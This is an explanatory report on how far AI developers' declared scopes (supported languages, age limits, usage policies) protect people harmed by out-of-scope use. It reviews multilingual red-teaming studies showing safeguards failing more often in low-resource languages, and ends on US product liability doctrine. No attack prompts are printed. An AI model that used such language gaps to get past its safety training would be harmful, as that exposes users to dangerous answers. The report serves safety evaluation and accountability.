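# Developer responsibility for model behavior outside its declared scope

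## What a declared scope is and what it claims to settle

Companies that train AI models usually publish limits on what the models are for, which together make up each model's declared scope. These limits may concern the languages a model supports, the fields where it should not be used, its users' ages and countries, or specific prohibited uses. Models usually still work outside their declared scope, and people continue to use them there. When someone is harmed by such use, the developer can point to the declaration and say that nobody should have been using the model that way. The strength of that defense depends on exactly what the developer declared and what it knew about the use it was ruling out.

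Meta released the Llama 3.1 language models in July 2024 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. The model card, a document that sets out a model's uses, tests and limits, lists eight supported languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Meta classes use in any other language as "out-of-scope", alongside illegal uses, but notes that the training data covered more than those eight languages. It also acknowledges that the model may produce text in languages that have not met its thresholds for safety and helpfulness. Meta "strongly" discourages conversation in those languages unless whoever builds the application first fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new examples) and adds controls. In the card's passage on values, Meta also describes Llama 3.1 as "meant to serve everyone".

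A builder who reads the whole model card learns that the model may well work in a ninth language, that Meta does not vouch for it there, and that anyone who fine-tunes it for that language is responsible for making it safe.

For Llama 4, Meta lists twelve supported languages for text in its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, adding Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese to the earlier list, and only English for understanding images. On the same page, Meta suggests a system prompt, the standing instructions that a builder places ahead of every conversation. It names the twelve languages and then tells the model to respond in whatever language the user speaks. A builder who copies it has, on its plain wording, told the model to answer a Swahili speaker in Swahili, which is not on the list. Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that builders may fine-tune Llama models for unsupported languages,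 provided they keep to the licence and the list of forbidden uses. Using an unsupported language is therefore not forbidden in itself, although the Llama 3.1 card puts unsupported languages and forbidden uses under the same heading.

Meta released its newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Its card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, has no closed list of languages. Meta reports training on more than 100, says it has not evaluated all of them, and warns that performance may drop outside "the strongly supported set". The card does not identify the languages in that set.

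### Where developers write their limits

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a record of one or two pages. They had in mind commercial face-analysis systems, which made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women that came to light only after the systems were in use. Most of the card therefore consists of test results broken down by group and condition. A section on intended use covers the main uses, the main users and the out-of-scope uses. They based the out-of-scope field on warning labels on food and toys, and they give modest examples, such as a warning against using a model on texts below a certain length and a note recommending a sister model for colour images. They let developers define the intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they like.

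"Model Cards for Model Reporting" uses two examples, a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. A smile detector performs one task, and its developer can list most of the ways to misapply it. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, so its scope has no natural limit and its developer has to choose one.

Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies. On that view, a card is partly a commitment that others can hold the developer to. Practice seems to have moved away from this aim. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records the concern that cards are written more for practitioners and regulators than for the people affected by a model's outputs. The out-of-scope field has also grown. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes potential misuse in that field, along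 with applications that the model's design does not cover.

*Building Trust* (2024) goes furthest, proposing a separate "Scope" field to exclude known issues that the producer cannot or does not intend to resolve. Its sample entry reads: "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." (A prompt injection is an instruction, hidden in text the model reads, that hijacks its behaviour.) The field gives people choosing a model a franker picture of it, and it saves people reporting hazards from wasting effort on complaints that the producer will decline. But while a label on a toy helps a parent decide what to buy, the Scope entry also lets the producer close a hazard report without fixing anything.

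An acceptable-use policy is a developer's list of forbidden or restricted uses, which customers accept by contract or licence. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a detailed current example, classes a recommendation to start, stop or adjust a medication, "including dose", as high-risk. Before such a recommendation reaches someone who might rely on it, a qualified person must review it, and the recipient must know that AI helped produce it. General information is exempt as long as nobody applies it to the individual's circumstances. The rule therefore covers advice on how much of a painkiller a particular child should take, but not an explanation of how the drug works.

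Terms of service are the contract between a company and its account holders, and they contain most limits on age and country. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set the minimum age at 13, or higher where national law sets a higher age of consent, and require a parent's permission for anyone under 18. OpenAI excludes countries under US embargo, and users agree not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the minimum age at 18 and limit use to a list of supported regions. Both companies sell general-purpose chat assistants, so the five-year difference in minimum age probably reflects law and company policy more than any measurement of how the assistants behave with a fourteen-year-old.

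For a model that people download, the licence serves as the terms of service. The Llama licences incorporate an acceptable-use policy, and the policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 include a geographic limit. According to Meta, companies and individuals based in the EU get no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A company based elsewhere may still build those models into a product and sell it to customers in the EU, so the limit does not keep the models' outputs away from Europeans. Muse Glimmer carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Meta instead puts the age limit in the model card, which states that the model is not intended for under-18s and requires deployers to assess and reduce the risks if minors may use their systems.

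### Four kinds of declaration

All these documents mix statements that serve quite different purposes, often under one heading. A useful way to sort the statements is by what would have to happen for each to protect anybody.

Some scope statements describe what the developer tested. Meta's statement that it has not evaluated Muse Glimmer in every training language shows builders where the evidence ends, but places no obligation on anyone. Such statements can also be less precise than they look. The Llama 3.1 card lists both Spanish and Thai as supported, yet Meta's own scores for the smallest model on a standard knowledge test are about 62 in Spanish and 50 in Thai.

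A warning goes further and advises against something, as Meta's "strongly discourage" does. Warnings work by changing what readers do, so their effect depends largely on who reads them. Meta addresses this one to people who build software, and someone using a finished app has probably never heard of a model card.

A contractual prohibition gives the developer rights against whoever breaks it, such as the right to cut off access, but it does not change the model. In late 2025 OpenAI's policy prohibited giving tailored advice that requires a licence, including legal and medical advice, unless a licensed professional was involved. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* told clients that the product would work as before, so users could still ask it medical and legal questions, and that the revision was essentially an attempt to limit liability for the answers. OpenAI's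 *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, has a narrower ban, which covers building or offering tools that give such advice to others. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their own prescription does not appear to break that rule.

Prohibitions are even weaker for downloaded models, because the developer cannot monitor for breaches. Meta confirms that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a Llama model running on someone else's machine. The Llama 3.1 language limit is probably not a prohibition at all. The licence requires users to obey the law and the acceptable-use policy, but neither the licence nor the policy mentions languages. The policy does forbid the unlicensed practice of medicine, and a reader who sees only the model card's out-of-scope entry could easily assume that this ban and the language limit have equal force.

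The last kind is a limit that the product enforces. Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that block or restrict some outputs, and it lets vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for looser settings. It also notes that triggering a block does not by itself indicate a breach of the policy. The enforced limit therefore differs from the written one, and someone judging a declaration needs to look at both. Of the four kinds, only enforcement changes what a user receives even if nobody has read a document. It also depends on who controls the model. A company can filter every reply from a model it hosts, but if it releases the parameters, whoever downloads them can train out any refusals the company trained in.

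The same limit can have a different status in different places. An age limit, for example, is a contract term at OpenAI but a statement of intention in the Muse Glimmer card, which assigns the consequences to someone else.

### Who owes what to whom

Three parties matter in most cases. The developer trains and releases a model. A deployer uses the model in its own service or work, such as a clinic that builds a messaging line on it. The user is the person who types the question. (Meta's cards call deployers "developers".) The documents tend to place responsibility on deployers and users. Meta tells deployers of Muse Glimmer to do their own safety testing for their applications and languages. NVIDIA (2026), which offers the same model for trial on its own service, repeats that deployers should test, and adds that users are responsible for the model's inputs and outputs and for adding guardrails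 before deployment.

The word "responsible" has several meanings in those sentences. One is liability, the obligation to compensate an injured person, which developers write about at length. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, the licensee is "solely responsible" for deciding whether a use is appropriate, Meta excludes indirect and consequential damages under any legal theory, and the licensee must cover Meta against third-party claims. OpenAI caps its total liability to a consumer at the greater of $100 and the past twelve months' fees for the service. Anthropic sets its cap at $100 or six months' fees, and excludes liability for damages, even foreseeable ones. Both companies acknowledge that local law may override these clauses.

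Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as shifting liability to users. It also quotes a lawyer, Brenda Leong, who thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is not their doctor. That is reasonable, but it applies only to people who chose to rely on the machine. A contract binds only those who accepted it, so it does not bind a child who swallows the wrong dose. The indemnity in the Llama licence also suggests this limit, since Meta would hardly need licensees to cover third-party claims if the licence could stop third parties from bringing them.

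A developer may also have separate duties to a regulator. A statute may require it to test, document or report, and an authority can penalise a failure even if no one was hurt. A private contract cannot waive these duties, but a declaration of scope may help shape them, because EU law defines a system's intended purpose partly by what its provider writes about it.

Developers also have moral or professional duties, so a developer that owes no damages might still have done wrong by leaving in place a known danger that was cheap to fix. OpenAI tells its customers that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations". The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, because it is hard to see how a policy that cannot release a doctor from a doctor's duties could release the company that wrote it from its own.

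### A wrong dose in Swahili

Suppose a developer releases a chat model with a card that lists its supported languages and omits Swahili. The training data included Swahili, however, and nothing prevents the model from replying in it. A Swahili speaker asks how much of a common medicine to take, and the model gives the wrong dose in fluent Swahili.

In this case, the omission shows at most where the developer's testing stopped. If the card also has a passage like Meta's, it includes a warning, written in English for people who build software. A rule like OpenAI's current one would not forbid the question, because the speaker is asking for herself and not advising anyone else. No enforced limit blocked the question either, since she got an answer. Whether she accepted any terms depends on how she reached the model. She probably ticked a box if she used the developer's own app, but she may never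 have seen the developer's name if she used a clinic's messaging line running on a downloaded copy.

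## Measuring what the model does outside its declared scope

A developer's list of supported languages records where it is prepared to vouch for its model, but the model's behavior in other languages has to be measured separately. Languages suit this measurement well because a tester can make the same request in dozens of them and compare the answers. The results bear directly on how useful the declaration is. A model that is fluent but less safe in an unlisted language will attract users and may hurt some of them, whereas one that produces gibberish will attract few.

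### Why ability spreads further than safeguards

Developers train language models on huge collections of web text. English dominates these collections, but they also contain many other languages, and a model learns something of them even if nobody planned it. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, call the result "incidental multilingualism". They contrast it with multilingualism by design, where the developer sets goals for each language and chooses data and tests to meet them. They say current models show usable competence in more than 100 languages.

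Safeguards come largely from a later and much narrower stage of training, in which the developer shows the model examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. Most of those examples are in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives several reasons. Native speakers are slow and expensive to recruit, and machine translation does not supply the local references that make a request dangerous in a particular place. Models asked to write or translate the examples often refuse, because the material is harmful by design.

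Safety training in English partly carries over to other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, and that training only in English does not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained several open models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, the models also became safer in languages left out of the training, by almost as much. The safety shortfall in other languages therefore seems to depend heavily on what developers choose to train on.

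*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why English training falls short. Prompts in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, connect only weakly to the patterns of activity inside a model that mark harmful requests in English. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is correlational, but this weak connection would explain how a model can interpret a request correctly and still fail to recognize that it should refuse.

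### Asking the model

One shortcut is to ask a model which languages it supports. Mukherjee and colleagues did this in May 2026 with five frontier models: Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 397B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They phrased the question 20 ways, always in English, and counted every language each model named at least once. The totals ranged from 18 for Gemini to 187 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude. Llama 4 Maverick's total was 183, but its individual lists varied from one language to 183, depending on the wording.

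The researchers then had each model write a sentence in every language it had named, and checked the sentences with a language identification program. Llama 4 Maverick produced a recognisable sentence in 134 languages. Only English remained across all 20 phrasings. Writing one recognisable sentence takes little skill, so 134 is best read as an upper estimate of how many of the languages it named the model can use well enough to be useful.

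Meta's documents name twelve supported languages for Llama 4, the family that includes Maverick, although the paper says that no major provider publishes such a list and that the researchers therefore had nothing official to check against. Maverick thus supports twelve languages according to Meta, 134 according to the sentence test and up to 183 according to its own answers. Users who haven't read the model card may well ask the chatbot, and its answer will probably include far more languages than Meta's list.

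### Understanding, answering and getting it right

A proper test has to look at what the model does. The order of the measurements matters, because each is hard to interpret without the one before:

1. Comprehension: whether the model understands ordinary requests in the language.
2. Willingness: whether it answers or declines.
3. Correctness: whether its answers are right, and in the language of the question.
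4. Unsafe-response rate: the share of test prompts to which it gives a harmful answer.
5. Native-speaker review of a sample of the answers and of any automatic scoring.

Testers who don't check whether a model understood a prompt can mistake incompetence for safety. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 openly harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers scored a sample of 2,160 answers for comprehension, helpfulness and harm. One model, Qwen3 32B, understood 99% of the English prompts but only 8% of the Yoruba ones. It gave harmful answers to 13% of the English prompts and 1% of the Yoruba ones. Judged by unsafe-response rates alone, Yoruba would look like the model's safest language, even though it refused only 1% of the Yoruba prompts.

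Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern. Its harmful answers fell from 34% in English to 11% in Yoruba, but its comprehension fell from 82% to 8%, and it sometimes just repeated the prompt. GPT-4o mini's harmful answers instead rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Its comprehension in Yoruba was 72%, and its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba.

Nigerian Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, and five of the six models understood it better than Yoruba. Four of the six gave harmful answers more often in Pidgin than in English. The danger may be greatest in languages that a model understands well enough to be helpful but that its safety training barely covered. But Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and gave harmful answers to only 6%, so better understanding does not have to bring more harm. Still, a developer that improves its model's Yoruba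 without extending the safeguards could make the model more dangerous to Yoruba speakers, so it needs to repeat the tests with each release.

Mukherjee and colleagues' main tests covered 203 languages. The researchers asked models to write short stories, hold conversations with a language learner, translate to and from English, and write computer programs from descriptions in each language. They expressly allowed the models to decline if they could not do a task reliably. The models typically attempted more than 94% of requests, and often more than 98%, but their accuracy was much lower. When they should have declined, they usually gave wrong output instead, such as a poor translation or a program that did not work.

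In translation, the models were also better at reading a language than writing it. The best translator, GPT-5.4, scored 45.5 translating into English and 35.4 translating out of it, on a 0 to 100 scale of overlap with a reference translation. A model may therefore understand a question better than it can phrase the answer. In a separate test of longer writing in 141 languages, the models were about equally good at staying in the requested language when it had plentiful resources. They differed most in the languages with the fewest resources, where broad claims of support were also the worst guide to performance.

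### Counting unsafe answers on both sides of the line

If a developer's list of supported languages marked the edge of safe behaviour, unsafe answers should be noticeably rarer in those languages than in unsupported ones. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, has data for a small test of this on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models whose card lists eight languages. Gaikwad ran 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, in English and five other languages. He excluded the 25 about copyright because they turned out to measure ability, as the model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

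Of the five other languages, Meta supports only Hindi for this model. The counts below are computed from the percentages in Gaikwad's results, and the grouping into supported and unsupported languages was added for this report.

| Language | Supported by Meta | Unsafe answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| Hindi | Yes | 7 of 75 | 9.3% |
| Swahili | No | 8 of 75 | 10.7% |
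| Bengali | No | 8 of 75 | 10.7% |
| Yoruba | No | 7 of 75 | 9.3% |
| Tagalog | No | 5 of 75 | 6.7% |
| Four unsupported languages together | No | 28 of 300 | 9.3% |

Hindi and the four unsupported languages have the same unsafe-response rate, and their rates are also close within each type of prompt. On short, self-contained requests, the rates are 4% for Hindi and 4.5% for the unsupported group. On requests that include a passage of background, they are 20% and 19%. In this sample, declared support did not separate the safer languages from the less safe ones. The visible difference was between English and all the other languages, and it is unlikely to be due to chance according to Gaikwad's statistical test (p = 0.0013).

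The exact match between Hindi and the others is partly luck. With 75 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for Hindi runs from about 5% to 18%, so the true rate could be half or nearly double that of the unsupported group. A machine translated the prompts, a small automatic classifier judged the answers, and no native speaker checked the Yoruba verdicts. Anyanwu and colleagues found that the same model understood only 8% of their Yoruba prompts, so equal rates in Hindi and Yoruba need not mean equal danger. Gaikwad regards the experiment as an existence proof and the rates as a lower bound, partly because translated prompts lose slang and local references.

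The list of supported languages is a better guide to safety in a much larger set of results. Neuwinger and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same eight supported languages, in 60 languages. It gave unsafe answers to 8.0% of the English prompts. Averaging the rates in their table gives 2.6% for the seven other supported languages and about twice that, 5.6%, for the 52 unsupported ones.

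The average is of limited use to someone who speaks a particular language. Dutch, which is unsupported, had the lowest rate at 0.4%, and 31 unsupported languages had lower rates than Hindi, a supported language, at 5.6%. Among the highest were Yoruba at 16.0%, Nepali at 15.7% and Japanese at 14.5%. Swahili was at 10.5%. Japanese has plenty of text to train on, so a shortage of training text cannot be the whole explanation. English, which developers train and test most, did worse than every other supported language. The same prompts produced quite different patterns in other models. Olmo 3.1 32B had a rate of 0.2% in English and averaged 13.7% in translation, while Qwen 3.5 27B stayed below 1% in both.

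There is some evidence that official support brings better protection. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four models with versions of the same models whose refusal mechanism had been disabled. This let them estimate how much safety training reduced harmful answers in each language, and how much it reduced the usefulness of answers to harmless questions that sound sensitive. In most of the non-English results, safety training gave less protection than in English and reduced usefulness more. Much of that loss of usefulness occurred without any refusal, because the answers became less complete and less practical.

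Thai on Llama 3.3 was an exception, because safety training gave slightly more protection in Thai than in English and reduced usefulness slightly more. Thai was the only one of the five non-English languages in the test that Meta supports for that model, and Yoon and colleagues think this is probably why. One language on one model is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the averages from the 60-language test. Yoon and colleagues also found that Qwen3 appeared to lose little usefulness in some languages only because its safeguards were not activating in them.

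A good safety result in one language is weak evidence of safety in neighbouring languages. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. English results can be especially misleading because, according to *AfriGuard* (2026), better safety performance in English often goes with a larger gap between English and African languages.

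### How much of the gap remains

The gap used to be far larger. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which harmful requests in low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. People still cite the 79% figure, but it describes a model that is long out of date.

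In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran a multilingual test from the same period on 13 newer models, collecting 81,900 answers in ten languages. The average unsafe-response rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were slightly safer in the low-resource group. Gemini 3 Pro was worse there by 2.8 percentage points, Mistral Large 3 by 8.8 and Llama 3.1 8B by 17.4.

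Results from July 2026 look similar. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect safety scores both in English and on a set of prompts in four languages, including English. The other twelve models averaged 0.03 lower on the four-language set than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. The published differences slightly understate the gap between English and the other three languages, because English makes up a quarter of the set. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, which implies about 0.49 in the other three.

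So some developers have almost closed the gap, at least on these tests and in these languages. Their progress makes it harder to treat weak safeguards outside English as a fixed property of the technology. People who use older open-weight models do not benefit, because a developer cannot update copies that others have already downloaded.

### Who judges the answers

Most of these rates depend on one AI model grading another's answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) reports a test of this method by government AI safety institutes and related offices. Teams from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK examined two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

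The teams produced more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. An automatic judge and human annotators both marked the answers, and the human verdict prevailed where they disagreed. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The result in every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result.

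The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best-performing language on one model and 14 below on the other. One model officially supported many of the languages, while the other listed only English. Comparing them could have shown how official support affects safety, but the institutes did not disclose which results belonged to which model.

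The automatic judge disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Errors that large can hide the differences between languages that a tester is trying to measure. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one exchange, someone who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also gave practical advice about the sample. The judge passed the answer because of the warning, while the human annotator failed it.

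Human marking has limits too. The institutes had few annotators for most languages, relied on a single run, and noticed that annotators sometimes changed their minds on a second look. Neuwinger and colleagues had native or fluent speakers with safety expertise check their test prompts. The speakers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

Even so, native speakers remain the best available standard. Sabadin and colleagues compared five open moderation systems with individual native speakers of eleven languages at telling hateful messages from harmless ones that look similar. The systems were less accurate in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, and they performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. If a developer lists the language only as "Hindi", readers can't tell whether it tested the Latin-letter form that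 many people type. Sabadin and colleagues also found that if testers count only false alarms, the language a system classifies worst can appear to be the one it treats most fairly. Yoruba looked safe on Qwen3 for much the same reason.

### Testing for the wrong dose

In the Swahili case, the model passed the first two checks and failed the third. It apparently understood the question, and it was willing to answer, but it gave the wrong dose. The unsafe-response tests described above would probably have missed this, because they consist largely of requests that a model should refuse or handle with care, and this was a legitimate question about how much medicine to take. A developer could honestly report a low unsafe-response rate in Swahili even if its model regularly gets doses wrong.

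To find the fault, the developer would need ordinary dosing questions, worded as Swahili speakers would word them, and someone qualified to mark the answers. Asking the same questions in English would show whether the trouble lies with the language or the model's medical knowledge. If the model answers 75 questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be around 4%. The developer would need about 300 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and only for the kinds of question in the test.

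A rough first check can be quick. Gaikwad's entire six-language experiment took about two hours on a laptop. Finding qualified Swahili speakers to mark medical answers would take longer and cost more, but automatic tools could at least show the developer where to look first.

The developer would then have to publish the results in a form that a Swahili speaker, or a clinic serving one, could use. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) warns against treating a phrase such as "across 14 languages" in a model card as evidence about any one of them. A developer should give the size and source of the test set for each language it makes a claim about, and say whether anyone verified it. Mukherjee and colleagues want developers to publish a dated list for each version of a model, with quality and safety results for every language, and to say where the model is supposed to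 decline. In this case, the Swahili entry would give the number of dosing questions the model got wrong, or state that it had not been tested on any.

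## Judging whether the outside use was foreseeable: product liability

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by their defective products. In most American states, it covers uses the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen, not just those it intended. A developer whose own tests show its model answering questions in Swahili would struggle to argue that such questions were unforeseeable. Skipping the tests would not help the developer much, because courts also consider what a careful manufacturer should have known.

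State judges make most product liability rules, which vary from state to state. The nearest thing to a common text is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts can adopt it, borrow parts of it or ignore it. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, found that it fitted Minnesota law well, with some gaps.

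### How an American claim works

A product liability claim requires a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property sold or supplied commercially, and extends the term to other things whose distribution and use are similar enough. A chat model is intangible and usually causes harm through words. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product, although two readers had relied on it and eaten poisonous mushrooms. A chatbot's error about a drug dose closely resembles the guide's error about mushrooms. The claimant's best reply is probably to attack the software's design, such as its training or missing filters, rather than the sentence it produced. Parties to lawsuits against chatbot companies have already disputed that distinction.

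The product must also be defective. Section 2 of the Restatement recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like a loose screw, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The test for inadequate warnings is the same, with a reasonable warning in place of the alternative design. Every intact copy of a model has the same parameters, so a claim over a wrong dose would normally concern design or warnings. Some states also let a claimant argue that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted that test in favour of weighing risk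 against utility.

Both kinds of claim depend on foreseeability. New Mexico's standard jury instruction (NMOneSource, *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse*) limits a supplier's duty to use "for a purpose or in a manner which could reasonably be foreseen". Under comment m to section 2 of the Restatement, sellers are similarly responsible for uses they can reasonably be expected to foresee, but need not guard against every conceivable abuse. *The Misuse of Product Misuse* (Adler and Popper, 2019) describes comment m as an attempt to confine liability to intended uses. In *Failure to Follow Warnings and Instructions* (In Compliance Magazine), product liability lawyer Kenneth Ross reads the Restatement as also covering foreseeable misuse, an interpretation that fits the wording better.

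Juries decide many of these disputes, and their verdicts are hard to predict. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, gives examples from a leading treatise. It was foreseeable that teenagers would pour cologne on a candle to scent it, but not that someone would throw a beer bottle at a utility pole. Courts have disagreed about whether it is foreseeable that a youth would rock a vending machine until it falls on him.

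Next, the defect must have caused the harm. A claimant who says the developer should have filtered dosing questions must show that a filter would probably have prevented the injury. If the complaint is about a missing warning, the parties dispute whether anyone would have heeded one.

Finally, the court considers the injured person's own conduct. Unforeseeable misuse often defeats a claim, but someone who carelessly misuses a product in a foreseeable way can still recover damages. Adler and Popper give the example of trimming tall weeds with a power mower. In most states, the injured person's carelessness reduces the damages. In one case about sauna equipment, the court cut the award because the user was 35% at fault. When Adler and Popper wrote, Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. still followed an older rule under which a careless claimant could recover nothing.

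### A crash is not an intended use

The modern treatment of "intended use" owes much to a car accident in Michigan in February 1964. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism back into his head. He complained that the car's design had made his injuries worse, though not that it had caused the crash, because a solid steering shaft ran from just in front of the front tyres straight towards the driver.

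In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), General Motors argued that nobody intends a car to collide with things, and that its duty covered only the intended use, whether or not it could foresee collisions. Another federal appeals court had accepted that argument two years earlier in *Evans v. General Motors*, but the Eighth Circuit called it "much too narrow and unrealistic". The court cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time in an accident that injured or killed someone. It also quoted a General Motors safety engineer who had written that car structures must be evaluated for two-car collisions.

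The ruling has limits. The judges assumed that the steering was defective and sent the case back without finding General Motors liable. They said a manufacturer need not build a car that is accident-proof or that floats, and should pay only for the injury that the design added. They also kept the usual rule that a manufacturer is not liable for a use that is both unintended and unforeseeable. Still, the court that had accepted the argument in *Evans* overruled it in 1977, according to the commentary in the New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13-1403 NMRA* (2025).

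*Larsen* makes it hard for a developer to rely on intention alone. A developer whose logs show thousands of Swahili conversations a day knows about them much as General Motors knew about crashes. The analogy is imperfect because a crash happens in the course of driving, which is what cars are for, whereas a developer can say that a conversation in Swahili is a separate activity that it expressly excluded.

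### Tyres tested to 85 miles an hour

That reply is harder to defend after the Fifth Circuit's *Lebouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980), an appeal under Louisiana law. Ford sold a 425-horsepower Mercury Cougar that could exceed 100 miles an hour and fitted it with tyres that Goodyear had designed and tested for a maximum safe speed of about 85. Ford knew about the mismatch. When Goodyear ran such tyres at 95 to 100 miles an hour for half an hour, about a tenth failed.

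One morning in June 1976, Shelby Leleux, who had been drinking all night, drove his Cougar at more than 100 miles an hour for about six minutes. The tread came off a rear tyre, and the crash killed him and seriously injured his passenger. The car's owner's manual stated that continuous driving above 90 required "high-speed-capability tires", but it did not state whether the tyres on the car were of that kind.

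Ford argued that this was misuse. The judges agreed that such speeds were not normal in the everyday sense, but "normal use" in Louisiana law covered every reasonably foreseeable use. Ford had marketed the car to young drivers, and its speed was part of the appeal. The judges thought it would be "blinking reality" to hold that Ford could not expect buyers to break the speed limit. Although any driver knows that speeding is risky, few would know that this tyre might lose its tread, so the danger was not obvious.

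A model that works beyond its supported languages closely resembles this case. The developer has tested up to one limit, the product keeps working past it, and the user gets no sign of where the limit lies. The Muse Glimmer card is also vague, like Ford's sentence about tyres, because it mentions a "strongly supported set" of languages without naming them. Marketing would matter too. A claimant could contrast Meta's description of Llama 3.1 as "meant to serve everyone" with its list of eight languages. Since even illegal speeding counted as normal use, a developer can't assume that forbidding a use makes it unforeseeable.

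Louisiana has since become friendlier to manufacturers. Its product liability statute now refers to "reasonably anticipated use", meaning what a manufacturer should expect of ordinary people in the same circumstances. In 1998 the full Fifth Circuit applied this standard to a man named Kampen, who had jacked up his daughter's car to find the source of a noise. He had not read the manual, which warned owners to use the jack only when changing tyres. The court ruled for the manufacturer, Isuzu. Unlike Ford, Isuzu had told owners exactly what not to do. A developer that wants similar protection would do better to name the untested languages and the danger than to list only the tested ones.

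### A lighter in a child's hands

Pennsylvania offers developers a narrower rule. In November 1993 a two-year-old took a disposable lighter from his mother's purse and started a fire that killed him, his mother and another of her children. The lighter had no child-resistant feature, and the family's representative sued its makers and distributors.

In *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2003), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reached different results on two forms of the claim. Under strict liability, a court considers whether the product was defective, not how careful the maker was. The lead opinion held that a product therefore has to be safe only for its intended user. Everyone agreed that the lighter was meant for adults, so the strict liability claim failed, regardless of how foreseeable it was that a toddler would pick one up.

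The court did, however, let the family's negligence claim, which concerns the maker's conduct, go forward. The family had evidence that children playing with lighters started fires that killed 120 people and injured 750 each year. The fires cost an estimated $300 to $375 million a year, or 60 to 75 cents for each lighter sold, while a safety device would have cost very little.

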